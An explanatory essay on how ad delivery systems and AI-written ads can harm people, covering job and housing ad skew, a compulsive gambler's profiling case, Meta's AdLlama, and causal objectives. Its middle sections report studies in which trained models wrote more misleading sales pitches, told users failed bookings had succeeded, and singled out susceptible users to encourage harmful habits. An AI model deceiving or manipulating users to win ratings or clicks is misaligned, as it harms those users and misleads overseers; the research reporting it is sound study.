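Scam ads harm people who see them, while job ads can harm people who would have applied but weren't shown the ad, and who will probably never know they missed it.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested whether Facebook's delivery system could cause this without help from advertisers. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads. In the main experiments, they ran different ads at the same time, for the same audience and with the same bidding strategy, so that each faced the same competition. Any difference in who saw the ads therefore had to come from how the system treated their content.

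Facebook reported the sex of the people it reached but not their race, so the researchers used public voter records to build audiences in which a person's region revealed their race. They also ran ads with a second audience, with the regions swapped, so that local tastes wouldn't look like racial differences.

The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, and asked Facebook to optimise for visits to a real job site. The table shows some of the most uneven results.

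| Job | Sex of the people reached | Race of the people reached |
|---|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men | 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women | |
| Taxi driver | | 75% Black |
| Janitor | Over 65% women | Over 75% Black |

The odds ratio that Braun and Schwartz used is about 51 for the lumber and cashier audiences, compared with 1.2 for the two Detroit police ads. Lumber work is stereotyped as male and supermarket work as female, so gender is much more useful for predicting clicks on those ads than on ads for two jobs in the same police department.

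The audiences for housing ads also differed by race. An ad for luxury rentals reached an audience that was 27% white, while one for cheap houses for sale reached an audience that was 49% white. The researchers found little difference by gender.

Small differences in predicted clicks can produce large differences in who sees an ad, because only the ad that wins the auction is shown. Suppose a supermarket bids $5 per click for a cashier ad, and the model estimates that 1.2% of women and 1.0% of men will click. Multiplying the bid by the estimated click rate gives the ad a score of 6 cents with women and 5 cents with men. If the best rival ad scores 5.5 cents with everyone, the cashier ad wins with women and loses with men, so no men see it even though they are only a sixth less likely to click. In practice, rivals' scores vary between auctions, so some men will see it.

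Facebook's predictions affected who saw an ad before anyone could react to it. Ali and colleagues took pictures that stereotypically appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the researchers aimed these ads at all American users, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% men for the invisible "female" ones. The visible versions had much the same audiences. Since viewers couldn't see the pictures, Facebook's software was evidently classifying them and using the results to decide who saw the ads.

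Competition from other advertisers also affected who saw the ads. When the researchers ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience was over 55% men for the smallest budget and under 45% men for the largest. Their explanation is that advertisers compete more for women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions to reach them. This would happen even if the system had no information about the ad's content.

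Ali and colleagues called these differences "skew" rather than discrimination. They studied only their own ads, and nobody measured how many people missed a job or a home. The differences might also reflect qualifications, for example if more men than women were able to do a particular job. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann controlled for this by comparing pairs of jobs that need the same qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. One pair was delivering pizza for Domino's and delivering groceries for Instacart. Facebook still delivered the ads in line with the existing proportions, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. This suggests that a large platform can deliver job ads without reproducing them.

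In June 2022 Meta settled a case in which the US Justice Department accused it of discrimination in housing ads, and it built the Variance Reduction System as part of the settlement. Once enough people have seen a housing ad, the system compares the mix of sexes and estimated races in that group with the mix among everyone the advertiser had made eligible to see it. It then raises or lowers the ad's value in later auctions to bring the two closer together. Meta used reinforcement learning to train the part that adjusts the value, rewarding it for narrowing the gap. The target for the end of 2023 was to keep the gap for sex to 10% or less in 91.7% of the ads, and the gap for estimated race to 10% or less in 81.0%.

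The system corrects the outcome without representing why men click less on a given ad. But it can also be rewarded for showing an ad to fewer people. Suppose a housing ad would reach 800 women and 400 men from an audience that is half women. The system could close the gap by showing the ad to 400 more men or to 400 fewer women, although showing it to fewer women wouldn't help anyone find a home.

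In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues pointed out that the settlement permits this kind of levelling down. The settlement also counts how often an ad is shown, not how many people see it, so showing an ad repeatedly to the same few men can improve the figures. In the researchers' tests with real ads, the system reduced the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a landlord with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They got better results with a simpler method that any advertiser could use, which suggests that the extra cost is avoidable.

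### Who sees the harmful ads?

Delivery systems can also concentrate bad ads on particular people. In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali, Goetzen and colleagues collected more than 32,000 ads that 132 American users saw over three months. They asked participants about the ads they had seen and used the answers to identify the kinds that people found problematic, such as scams and clickbait. Older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to see these ads.

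Advertisers chose no specific audience for 22% of the problematic ads, so deliberate targeting of older people cannot explain who saw those ads. The researchers concluded that Facebook's delivery system played a significant part in the uneven exposure. For the other 78%, the advertisers' choices are difficult to separate from the system's. A panel of 132 people is too small for precise estimates about any one group, and seeing a scam ad does not necessarily mean losing money to it.

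### A compulsive gambler as a high-value customer

An English court case provides much more detail about one person, a customer of a betting company. The company sent the customer e-mails and offers directly, without an ad auction, but it used predictive models to decide whom to contact.

The claimant, known as RTM, activated an account with Sky Betting and Gaming in April 2017 while he was gambling compulsively. The company began sending him marketing that July. The marketing continued until late 2018 or early 2019, when Sky suspended his account for safer-gambling reasons, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428*. The Guardian reported that he received at least 1,389 marketing e-mails in 2017 and 2018 and often deposited money as a direct result. In August 2018 alone, the company selected him for 114 e-mail campaigns. Some of the offers had to be accepted quickly, according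 to the judgment quoted by Bailiwick Express, so they are a real example of the countdown offer.

Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that Sky kept around 500 pieces of behavioural data on each customer and updated them continuously. Sky fed them into "propensity models", which predict what a customer will do next. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* describes several. One predicted whether someone who bets on sport before a match would also bet during it, which showed the marketing team who might respond to encouragement. Another identified customers with abnormally high activity in a particular game, so that the company could improve its offers to them.

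The modelling classed RTM as a "high-value" customer. His frequent deposits and quick responses to offers were valuable to Sky, but they were also symptoms of his compulsion. A wealthy man who enjoys betting might leave a similar record for a while. Sky's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk. A model that predicts revenue without representing why people bet can rank a customer higher as his gambling problem gets worse.

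Sky had a separate safeguard that was supposed to stop marketing to high-risk customers, but it never did so for RTM. The judge found that Sky had set the financial triggers too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was gambling all the money he could get. Sky could have chosen lower triggers without changing its models. The UK's data regulator reprimanded Sky in 2024 over its use of cookies the previous year, but found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

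RTM sued for compensation, and in January 2025 the High Court ruled in his favour. The main issue was whether he had consented to the cookies, profiling and marketing. He had clicked the buttons, but Mrs Justice Collins Rice held that his consent fell short of what the law required, because he hadn't thought about what he was agreeing to and his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) notes that she confined her decision to the facts of this case and the period it covered, because the industry had since changed its practices.

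The Court of Appeal set the ruling aside in April 2026. Lord Justice Warby (2026), in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, held that the test for consent is objective. A company must prove that the customer did something that signified agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what the customer was thinking, and the customer's vulnerability is irrelevant to whether he consented. The other two judges agreed. The court sent the case back to the High Court, where RTM's claims that Sky used his data unfairly remain open.

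The appeal also revised the account of how the profiling worked. Warby found no evidence that Sky had used cookies to personalise the e-mails and offers RTM complained about. The company had built its profiles mainly from his transactions. A company's own sales records may therefore be enough for this kind of profiling, without tracking people across the internet.

RTM says that the marketing made him gamble more and lose more. No court has yet decided how much of his loss it caused, because the trial dealt only with liability. His frequent deposits after e-mails suggest that the marketing had an effect, but he also gambled a great deal anyway. As with sales credited to ads, nobody knows what would have happened without the marketing. There is much stronger evidence of what the company's models selected him for.

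### How much do ads cost the average user?

Cases like these can't show how common such harm is or whether ads leave users worse off overall. Facebook can study the average effect unusually well because for years it has withheld ads from a randomly chosen 0.5% of its users.

*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared Facebook users who saw no ads with users who saw ads as usual. The study measured how much 53,083 users would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a while. Their choices had real consequences, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. If ads were a serious burden, users without them should have valued Facebook more and so demanded more money to give it up.

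In the 2024 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users with and without ads valued Facebook. The median value was $31.95 a month, and the smallest difference they could reliably detect was $3.18. They concluded that the median cost of ads to users was unlikely to be more than about 10% of that value. Either people don't mind the ads much, or benefits such as discovering useful products offset the annoyance.

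This is strong evidence about how people experience ads in their feed, because Facebook had formed the groups at random and people had lived with or without ads for far longer than any ordinary test lasts. Four of the seven authors work at Meta. The "no ads" group also saw a few ads, which would make the measured effect of ads slightly too small.

A more important limit is that the experiment measured how much users value Facebook. Collis notes in slides about the experiment that a full account would also have to include what happens when people click an ad and buy something. Someone who overpaid for shoes or lost money to a fake investment might still value Facebook exactly as before, because their friends are there. Both groups also used the same service, which Meta designed to earn money from ads. Any harm from that design, such as a feed that keeps people scrolling, affects both groups,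 so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

In *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti compared products from targeted ads shown to nearly 500 people with what each person could have found through an ordinary web search. When the same product appeared in both, it cost roughly 10% more in the ad. The sellers in the ads were also more than twice as likely to have a poor rating from the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that rates companies.

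The auction may help explain the higher prices. Suppose two shops buy the same shoes for $60, and one sells them for $80 while the other charges $88. The first makes $20 on each sale and the second $28, so the second can afford to bid 40% more for a purchase. It will win the auction unless its higher price reduces the chance of a purchase by more than about 29%. People comparing the shops side by side would mostly choose the cheaper one, but someone who sees a single ad in a feed may never make the comparison. The shop sets the higher price, and the ranking system rewards it with the ad placement.

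Mustri and colleagues did not measure how often people bought these products or what they would have bought otherwise. A man who would never have looked for running shoes without the ad might be happy with a pair that cost $8 too much, but if he was about to search for them anyway, the ad cost him $8. Their results are compatible with the Facebook experiment because they concern the prices of advertised products, while the experiment concerns how people value Facebook itself.

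The average loss can also be small when a few people lose a lot. Suppose one user in 10,000 loses $20,000 a year to scam ads and nobody else loses anything. On a platform with three billion users, that would be 300,000 victims and $6 billion a year. The average loss would be about 17 cents a month per user, a nineteenth of the smallest difference the Facebook experiment could detect. The median would not change, because the median user lost nothing. A sample of 53,083 people would contain about five victims.

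The measure can count some harm as a benefit. The High Court accepted that RTM wanted Sky's marketing and perhaps craved it. If researchers had asked him in 2018 how much he would need to be paid to give up his betting account for a month, he might have named a very large sum. His compulsion would then have raised the average answer, and with it the estimated value of the service.

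## What changes when language models write the ads or talk to the customer?

A ranking system can show someone a countdown offer only if an advertiser has made one. Models such as GEM score finished ads, so the worst ad a person can see is the worst one in the pool. A language model removes that limit because it writes the message itself, and it can write a different one for every product or person.

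A language model that writes ads also has far more possible actions than a system that chooses among existing ones. A shop with five ads gives the ranking system five choices. If a language model has ten reasonable options for each word of a 20-word ad, it can write 10²⁰ different ads. Showing each of them once would take more than 700,000 years, even if 3.6 billion people each saw 100 a day. A contextual bandit can't try every ad on many people, so the system has to estimate how people would respond to texts that nobody has seen. Training may then teach the language model to write texts that score well only because the estimate is wrong.

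A company can avoid this by keeping the choices few. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (Abboud, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends messages to users of a ride and food delivery app. People maintain the wording, and the system picks the tone, greeting, offer and time. With four tones, three greetings and five offers, it would have 60 combinations but only 12 options to learn about. To try to estimate what a message added, the system compares the change in a user's activity after the message with the change among similar users who got none. The designers also wanted to avoid the false statements that language models produce.

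In a three-week trial with 6.4 million users, the share of people using each of four promoted features rose by about 0.1 to 0.45 percentage points. The test group got the trial's notifications in addition to the usual ones, so some of the gain may come from sending more notifications.

### How Meta trained a model to write ads that get clicks

When an advertiser types an ad into Meta's Text Generation tool, the tool suggests other versions, and the advertiser can run up to five, with or without edits. Meta trained the first model behind the tool, released in November 2023, to imitate a set of curated ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta then trained a model of this kind to write ads that get clicks. The resulting model, AdLlama, is based on a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters,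 which makes it much smaller than GEM.

The researchers began with ads for which advertisers had themselves written several texts with the same image, title and target audience. They selected English texts that had been shown at least 2,000 times and formed about 7 million pairs. They treated the text with the higher click rate in each pair as the better one.

These labels are noisy. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 views, the worse text will get more clicks nearly 30% of the time. The delivery system may also have shown the two texts to different people, as it did with the Detroit job ads, so some labels may reflect the audience more than the wording.

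Next, the researchers trained a reward model, which gives each text a score *r*. The scores are fitted so that the chance of text 1 beating text 2 is

1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

A lead of 0.28 means a 57% chance of winning. The reward model picked the better text in about 57% of the pairs it had not trained on, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Finally, the language model wrote new ads, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring texts more likely. PPO maximised the average of

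score − β × drift − α × length,

where drift measures how far the model's word choices have moved from those of the original model, and β and α set the size of the two penalties. Suppose β is 0.1 and length doesn't matter. A model whose ads score 1.2 on average but which has drifted by 5 gets 0.7, while one that scores 1.0 and has drifted by 1 gets 0.9, so training favours the second.

The penalty matters because the reward model was trained only on ads that people wrote, and its scores become less reliable as the text moves away from them. Even with the penalty, PPO kept raising the score after the ads had started to become irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers therefore used a second reward model, trained on other data, and a small number of human judgements to choose an earlier version of the ad-writing model.

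Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers, giving about half of them AdLlama and the rest an improved imitation model. The click rate was roughly 3.1% with the imitation model and 3.3% with AdLlama. That is a relative gain of 6.7%, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their ads, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8, though they didn't create more ads. More versions give the delivery system more to choose from, which could account for part of the extra clicks. The trial therefore measures the effect of giving advertisers the tool, not only the effect of better wording.

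Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks as a proxy for sales. They would have preferred to use purchases, but those are so rare that the data were too noisy. The trial's outcomes were clicks, displays, ads and versions. The researchers did not report whether the texts were true, what people did after clicking, or whether they were glad they had clicked. The limitations they discuss include creativity, following an advertiser's instructions and the variety of ads on the platform, but not accuracy.

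Training a language model for clicks can lead it to make false claims, even if nobody set out to reward them. Suppose honest shops write "waterproof" only about waterproof shoes, and people often click on those ads. The reward model learns that the word goes with clicks, but its training data don't record why the shops used it. A language model trained on those scores may then add "waterproof" to an ad for canvas shoes. In Meta's tool, the main safeguard is the advertiser, who knows what the shoes are made of and has to select each text before customers see it.

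### What winning customers does to honesty

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether a model that learns to win customers becomes less truthful. They used two open models, Qwen and Llama, with about 8 billion parameters each. Each model wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 electronic products on Amazon, using the product's description and following instructions to stay truthful. For each product, 20 simulated customers, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on both pitches and picked one.

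The researchers trained the models in two ways. The first method trained them only on the pitch that most customers preferred, while the second also trained them to predict the customers' comments. The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 other products and had GPT-4o flag pitches that misrepresented the product. People checked 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with 18.

One pitch for a watch case shows the kind of change the researchers were looking for. The untrained model didn't mention the material. After training on choices, the model wrote of "high-quality materials", and after training on choices and comments, it described soft, flexible silicone. The product description contained nothing about silicone.

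The table gives the results for two sets of simulated customers, one described by short biographies and the other by facts such as age and income. If training made no difference, a model would win 50% of contests against its untrained version.

| Model | Customers described by | Trained on | Contests won | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Biographies | Choices | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
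| Llama | Biographies | Choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama | Age, income and so on | Choices | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Llama | Age, income and so on | Choices and comments | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% |
| Qwen | Biographies | Choices | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Biographies | Choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Qwen | Age, income and so on | Choices | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% |
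| Qwen | Age, income and so on | Choices and comments | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.23% |

Misleading pitches became more common in every row, but the average increase was small, at less than 0.4 percentage points, or about four more misleading pitches per 1,000. The paper's best-known figure, a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, is the rise from 2.28% to 2.60% in the second row. The abstract reports it alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain comes from the first row, where deception rose by only 5.7%. The gain is the amount by which the share of contests won exceeded 50%.

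Chance could explain much of this. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times, and the 14% rise disappears in two of those runs, where 2.54% of pitches were misleading both before and after training. Qwen's two rates before training, 0.91% and 1.17%, differ by about as much as many of the changes in the table, even though neither set of customers had influenced it yet. The rise from 2.44% to 3.58% is more reliable because it appeared in all three runs.

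Models also didn't need to mislead customers to win them. Qwen's honesty barely changed when it achieved its best result, 57.8%, and it gained almost no extra wins when its misleading pitches increased most. The experiment suggests that training a model to win does nothing to keep it honest and sometimes makes it less honest.

The effects outside sales were larger but less consistent. Qwen and Llama wrote social media posts about news articles for the customers with biographies. Training on choices and comments raised the share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8%, but lowered Llama's share from 7.8% to 5.5%.

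The extra persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But these people had only the descriptions to go by, and they didn't buy anything. A real customer who receives a plastic case instead of a silicone one can return it and leave a bad review. Training a system on returns and reviews would therefore somewhat discourage the false claim, while training it on clicks would not.

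Training on comments taught the models to predict *why* customers preferred one pitch to another, which click predictors never learn. This made the models slightly more persuasive on average, but El and Zou found that the two kinds of training had similar effects on harmful content overall.

When the researchers tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's paid service, OpenAI's checks rejected the election data, but the researchers found no comparable restriction on training for sales.

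### Finding the users who can be fooled

A chatbot that talks to customers can also adapt to each one during the conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens if a company trains such a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

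The setting closest to commerce was a booking assistant. Users asked it to book a flight, but the booking software returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant would claim the booking had worked, ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or try to talk the user out of the trip by mentioning the weather in New York. A company that counted good ratings as successes would have recorded an improvement.

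In another setting, simulated users told the chatbot about a harmful habit that tempted them, such as drug use. Some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. The researchers described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from such cues and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

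The reward explains why the model would single out susceptible users. Encouraging everyone would please 20 users in 1,000 and annoy most of the other 980, while encouraging only the 20 pleases them without annoying the rest. This targeting also makes the problem hard to find. A company that read 100 conversations at random would come across two susceptible users on average, and about 13% of the time it would come across none. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

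Williams and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the harmful behaviour. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training helped only slightly, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could lead a company to believe wrongly that the model was safe. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

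When the trained models wrote out their reasoning before replying, some of it was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, the reasoning had become distorted so that it justified whatever training had rewarded. A system's stated reasons can therefore be an unreliable guide to why it acts as it does.

These users were simulated too, and the researchers wrote signs of gullibility into their descriptions. Real people give fewer and less obvious cues, and nobody knows how many would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. The researchers consider it plausible that small minorities would, and the result about targeting requires no more than that. They say that another of their settings, in which users were happy after following bad advice, is unrealistic.

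Still, the study weakens the objection that purchases are too rare for an ad system to find a plan tailored to one person's weaknesses. A language model has already learned from human writing what gullible people are like and how others talk them into things. In the study, the model began using that knowledge after only a few rounds of training to get high ratings.

### Ads beside the answers

Chatbots have begun to carry ads. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers for some users in the United States. It promised that ads would not influence the answers and that advertisers would not see people's conversations. Meta had announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and ads they see elsewhere on its apps.

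Google has widened the data it may use for ads. In 2021 its privacy policy ruled out personalised ads based on what people keep in Gmail, Drive or Photos. A new version took effect on 16 October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20*. In one example in the new policy, Search may use data from apps that a person has connected "to personalize content, including ads".

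Keeping ads out of the chatbot's answers protects users from one obvious abuse, in which a shoe company pays for the chatbot to recommend its shoes, but it doesn't limit what the ad system can learn from the conversation. A click on a running-shoe ad doesn't reveal why the person clicked, just as Bob's clicks on articles about student politics didn't reveal his reasons. In a conversation, a man may explain that he wants to start running because his doctor has frightened him about his heart. An ad system could use this to show him a suitable beginner's shoe or whichever ad sells best to frightened people.

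The separation also does not restrict how the company trains the chatbot to answer. If the company rewards replies that get good ratings or keep people talking, the chatbot may learn to flatter its users even if no advertiser is involved, and longer conversations leave more room for ads.

### Who answers for an ad that AI has edited?

Meta's tools now change some ads without the advertiser asking. The online bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made. An account update had switched on a generative AI feature, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*. The agency Exverus told the trade magazine Adweek that Meta's AI had added links, translated text and generated images from brands' own photos, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had turned the features on. Exverus took down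 running ads to remove the changes.

In October 2026 Meta published new terms for businesses, with a section on AI features. Adweek interpreted the section as making advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever these features create or change, including features Meta turns on itself. Rijo (2026) explains in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* that earlier wording had made advertisers responsible for AI output when they chose to use the tools.

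The new terms never took effect. Meta postponed them from 30 October to 20 November, then paused them on 5 November without setting a new date (Tameez, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, 2026). Reuters' *Meta delays indefinitely its rollout of new commercial terms after publishers’ concerns* (2026) reports that publishers and advertisers had complained to competition authorities that the terms would give Meta an unlimited right to use their content for its AI services, a claim Meta denied. The pause also covers Meta's separate terms for AI-made ads.

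Those terms already leave most of the risk with advertisers who choose the tools. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* makes them responsible for previewing AI-made ads before publishing, and doesn't guarantee that suggested text is accurate. Meta also limits its liability to $100 or the fees the advertiser paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. If a shop spends $1,000 a year on ads, and AI text that wrongly promises waterproof shoes costs it $20,000 in refunds, it could recover at most $1,000 from Meta, if anything.

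Holding the advertiser responsible for text it has approved makes some sense, since it has knowledge of the product that Meta's model lacks. It makes less sense when Meta changes the ad without asking, because the advertiser can't correct a claim it hasn't seen. Meta would then gain from the extra clicks while someone else bore the consequences of the errors, so it would have less reason to measure accuracy.

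People who see an ad cannot always tell that AI helped make it. Meta adds information about AI to some ad images, but not when its tools made only minor changes, such as resizing or colour correction, or when the advertiser used another company's AI tools.

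## Would a causal model or a different objective protect users?

An ad system that can estimate an ad's effects, or represent how they come about, is better at earning whatever reward its designers chose. This causal knowledge can therefore serve users or make them easier to exploit. Critics who blame the harms on a missing causal model imply that having one would make users safer, but that depends on the reward.

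### Paying only for what an ad changes

Suppose advertisers paid only for an ad's incremental effect, measured by withholding the ad from some people at random. The shop in the earlier example would stop paying ad fees on most of Ana's purchases, since she buys there anyway. It would spend the money on reaching people like Ben, who may be glad to learn that the shop exists.

Amazon has tried ranking its own recommendations, rather than paid ads, by incremental effect. *Mitigating Targeting Bias in Content Recommendation with Causal Bandits*, by Zhao, Goodman and colleagues, describes how different Amazon teams compete to place boxes of suggestions, called widgets, on its shopping pages. The old system credited a widget with everything valuable a customer did for a period after seeing it, such as the next 100 minutes, so a team could get a high score by aiming its widget at big spenders. The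 new system uses a baseline model to predict what each customer would have done without seeing the widgets, and subtracts that from what the customer did.

| Widget | Shown to | Value after seeing it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All customers | 5.42 | 0.08 |
| B | All customers | 6.14 | 0.24 |
| C | High-value customers only | 7.70 | 0.15 |
| D | High-value customers only | 3.74 | −0.09 |
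| E | All customers | 3.48 | −0.11 |
| F | All customers | 3.58 | 0.03 |

Widget C led on the old measure, but widget B had the larger effect. Across seven results from five live experiments, the new ranking raised Amazon's overall measure of value by 0.05% to 0.13%, and four of the gains were statistically significant. The cleanest way to train the baseline is to hide the widgets from some customers at random, but the version that did this gained only 0.05%, which could have been due to chance. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak result to the value lost by hiding useful content.

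A model that estimates the effect of an offer can also direct it to someone it would harm. Suppose a betting company can send one offer. It would raise a wealthy customer's weekly deposits from £500 to £505, and a compulsive gambler's from £100 to £160. A model that predicts deposits would send the offer to the wealthy customer, but one that estimates effects would send it to the gambler, whose deposits would rise by £60 rather than £5. The company could instead use that estimate to decide whom to leave alone, but rewarding the system for extra deposits favours sending the gambler the offer.

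Modelling *why* people respond would make the system more precise without changing its aim. It could distinguish Ben, who needed information, from the man who buys when a clock hurries him, and show each whatever gets a response. The chatbot that learned to encourage harmful habits only in susceptible users did something similar, having learned enough about people to identify who would reward it.

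### What a system has to learn to keep working

A system may also acquire causal knowledge that nobody meant to give it. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any system that decides well under a wide enough range of changed conditions must have learned a causal model of its environment.

In their set-up, the system receives some information and makes one decision, and its reward depends on that decision and on the surroundings. Someone then changes the surroundings, for instance by fixing the value of one quantity, and tells the system what changed. The system has to choose well without retraining. Its regret, δ, is the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible policy.

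If δ is zero for every such change and every random mixture of them, then in almost all environments the system's decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causes behind its reward, including how strongly each affects the others. If δ is small but above zero, the reconstruction has errors that grow roughly in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.

The proof works by finding the points where the best decision switches. Suppose a system shows either a shoe ad or a frying-pan ad and gets a reward of 1 if the ad matches what the person wants. Everyone wants one or the other, and a share *p* wants shoes. An experimenter makes a randomly chosen fraction *q* of people want shoes and leaves the rest alone, so the share becomes

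*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*.

A perfect system changes from pan ads to shoe ads when this share passes 50%. If it switches at *q* = 20%, then *p* must be 37.5%. The experimenter repeats the test with the date set to January, and the system switches at *q* = 10%, so *p* is 44.4%. January therefore makes about seven more people in every hundred want shoes. The experimenter learns this from the system's choices, without looking inside it. The system could switch at the right points only if its policy reflected January's effect.

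Today's ad systems mostly avoid this requirement by retraining. Meta's long-term value system could adapt once some users' behaviour had changed, but it would have needed new data after the imagined ban on countdown clocks. To choose ads well from the first day of the ban, a system would need to have already learned which ads relied on users' habit of hurrying.

The theorem does not cover ads that change people, because it assumes that the decision does not influence the surroundings that determine the reward. In the example, showing a shoe ad doesn't make anyone want shoes. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do influence those surroundings, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

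A later theorem does allow actions to change the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a system that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as *n* smaller goals in order. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can query the system's policy can then work out the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

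√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose an ad moves 10% of people into a habit of hurried buying, and δ is 0.1. If the system can handle goals with only two parts, the error in estimating that 10% from its policy could be as large as 45 percentage points, so the policy reveals almost nothing about the habit. With 50 parts, the error is at most about 6 points, and with 1,000 parts about 1.4. The paper also proves that a system pursuing only immediate results can perform its task perfectly while its policy reveals nothing about these probabilities. An ad system that cares only about the next click may therefore need no model of how ads change people.

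The theorem does not show that Meta's planner must contain such a model, because it applies to systems that pursue many goals and the planner pursues only one, more conversions. The theorem also assumes that the system can observe the whole state and that the environment's rules stay the same, but a person's wants are hidden and people change. The result is more relevant to a general-purpose AI agent that a company uses as a salesperson.

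Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that a system with an accurate causal model can find the best policy for *any* reward that depends on the quantities in the model, without new data. A system whose model is good enough to keep sales up after a ban on countdown clocks could also use it to find the ads that people are least likely to regret, or the quickest way to sell heart monitors to frightened men, depending on the reward. The model would also help auditors, who need to know what causes what to apply formal definitions of harm and manipulation.

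### Removing the credit for changing people

One remedy uses a causal model to change what the system is rewarded for. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a quantity delicate if it is hard to say what value it should have and if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Political beliefs and a customer's wants are examples. Designers cannot reward the "right" wants, because nobody can write down what those are, but they can stop rewarding the system for changing a customer's wants.

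A path-specific objective excludes any reward that an ad earns by changing the delicate quantity, which here is what the woman wants. To score an ad, the designer estimates what she would have wanted later if the system had shown her a default ad, then calculates the reward as though she had seen the real ad but had those later wants. The expected purchases in the table are invented numbers.

| Ad | Ordinary total | Part gained by changing her wants | Path-specific score |
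|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown offer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Guide to running shoes | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

An ordinary planner shows her the countdown offer, while one trained on the path-specific score shows her the guide. But suppose the guide gives her a new love of running, and 0.03 of its total comes from this. The path-specific score excludes the effects of welcome and unwelcome changes alike, so the guide's score drops to 0.07 and the second planner shows her the countdown offer too.

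A path-specific objective also lets the system benefit from changes it had no incentive to make. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, which is worth 10 points, and the long way round is worth 1. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river. A robot with a path-specific objective goes the long way, but if the person has ended up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. In advertising, a system trained this way would have no incentive to create a habit of hurried buying, but it would still sell to people who had picked up the habit from another company's ads.

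The designer needs to know a good deal before any of this works:

- a causal diagram that separates what the customer wants from everything else that affects sales
- some way of observing those wants, at least partly
- a default to compare against, such as a trusted policy or the customer's wants at the start
- a decision about which quantities are delicate, which is an ethical choice

Experiments alone cannot produce the scores when an ad's effects unfold over several steps, because nobody can show a user one ad while her wants develop as if she had seen another. The designer has to simulate that case, so the scores are only as accurate as the simulator.

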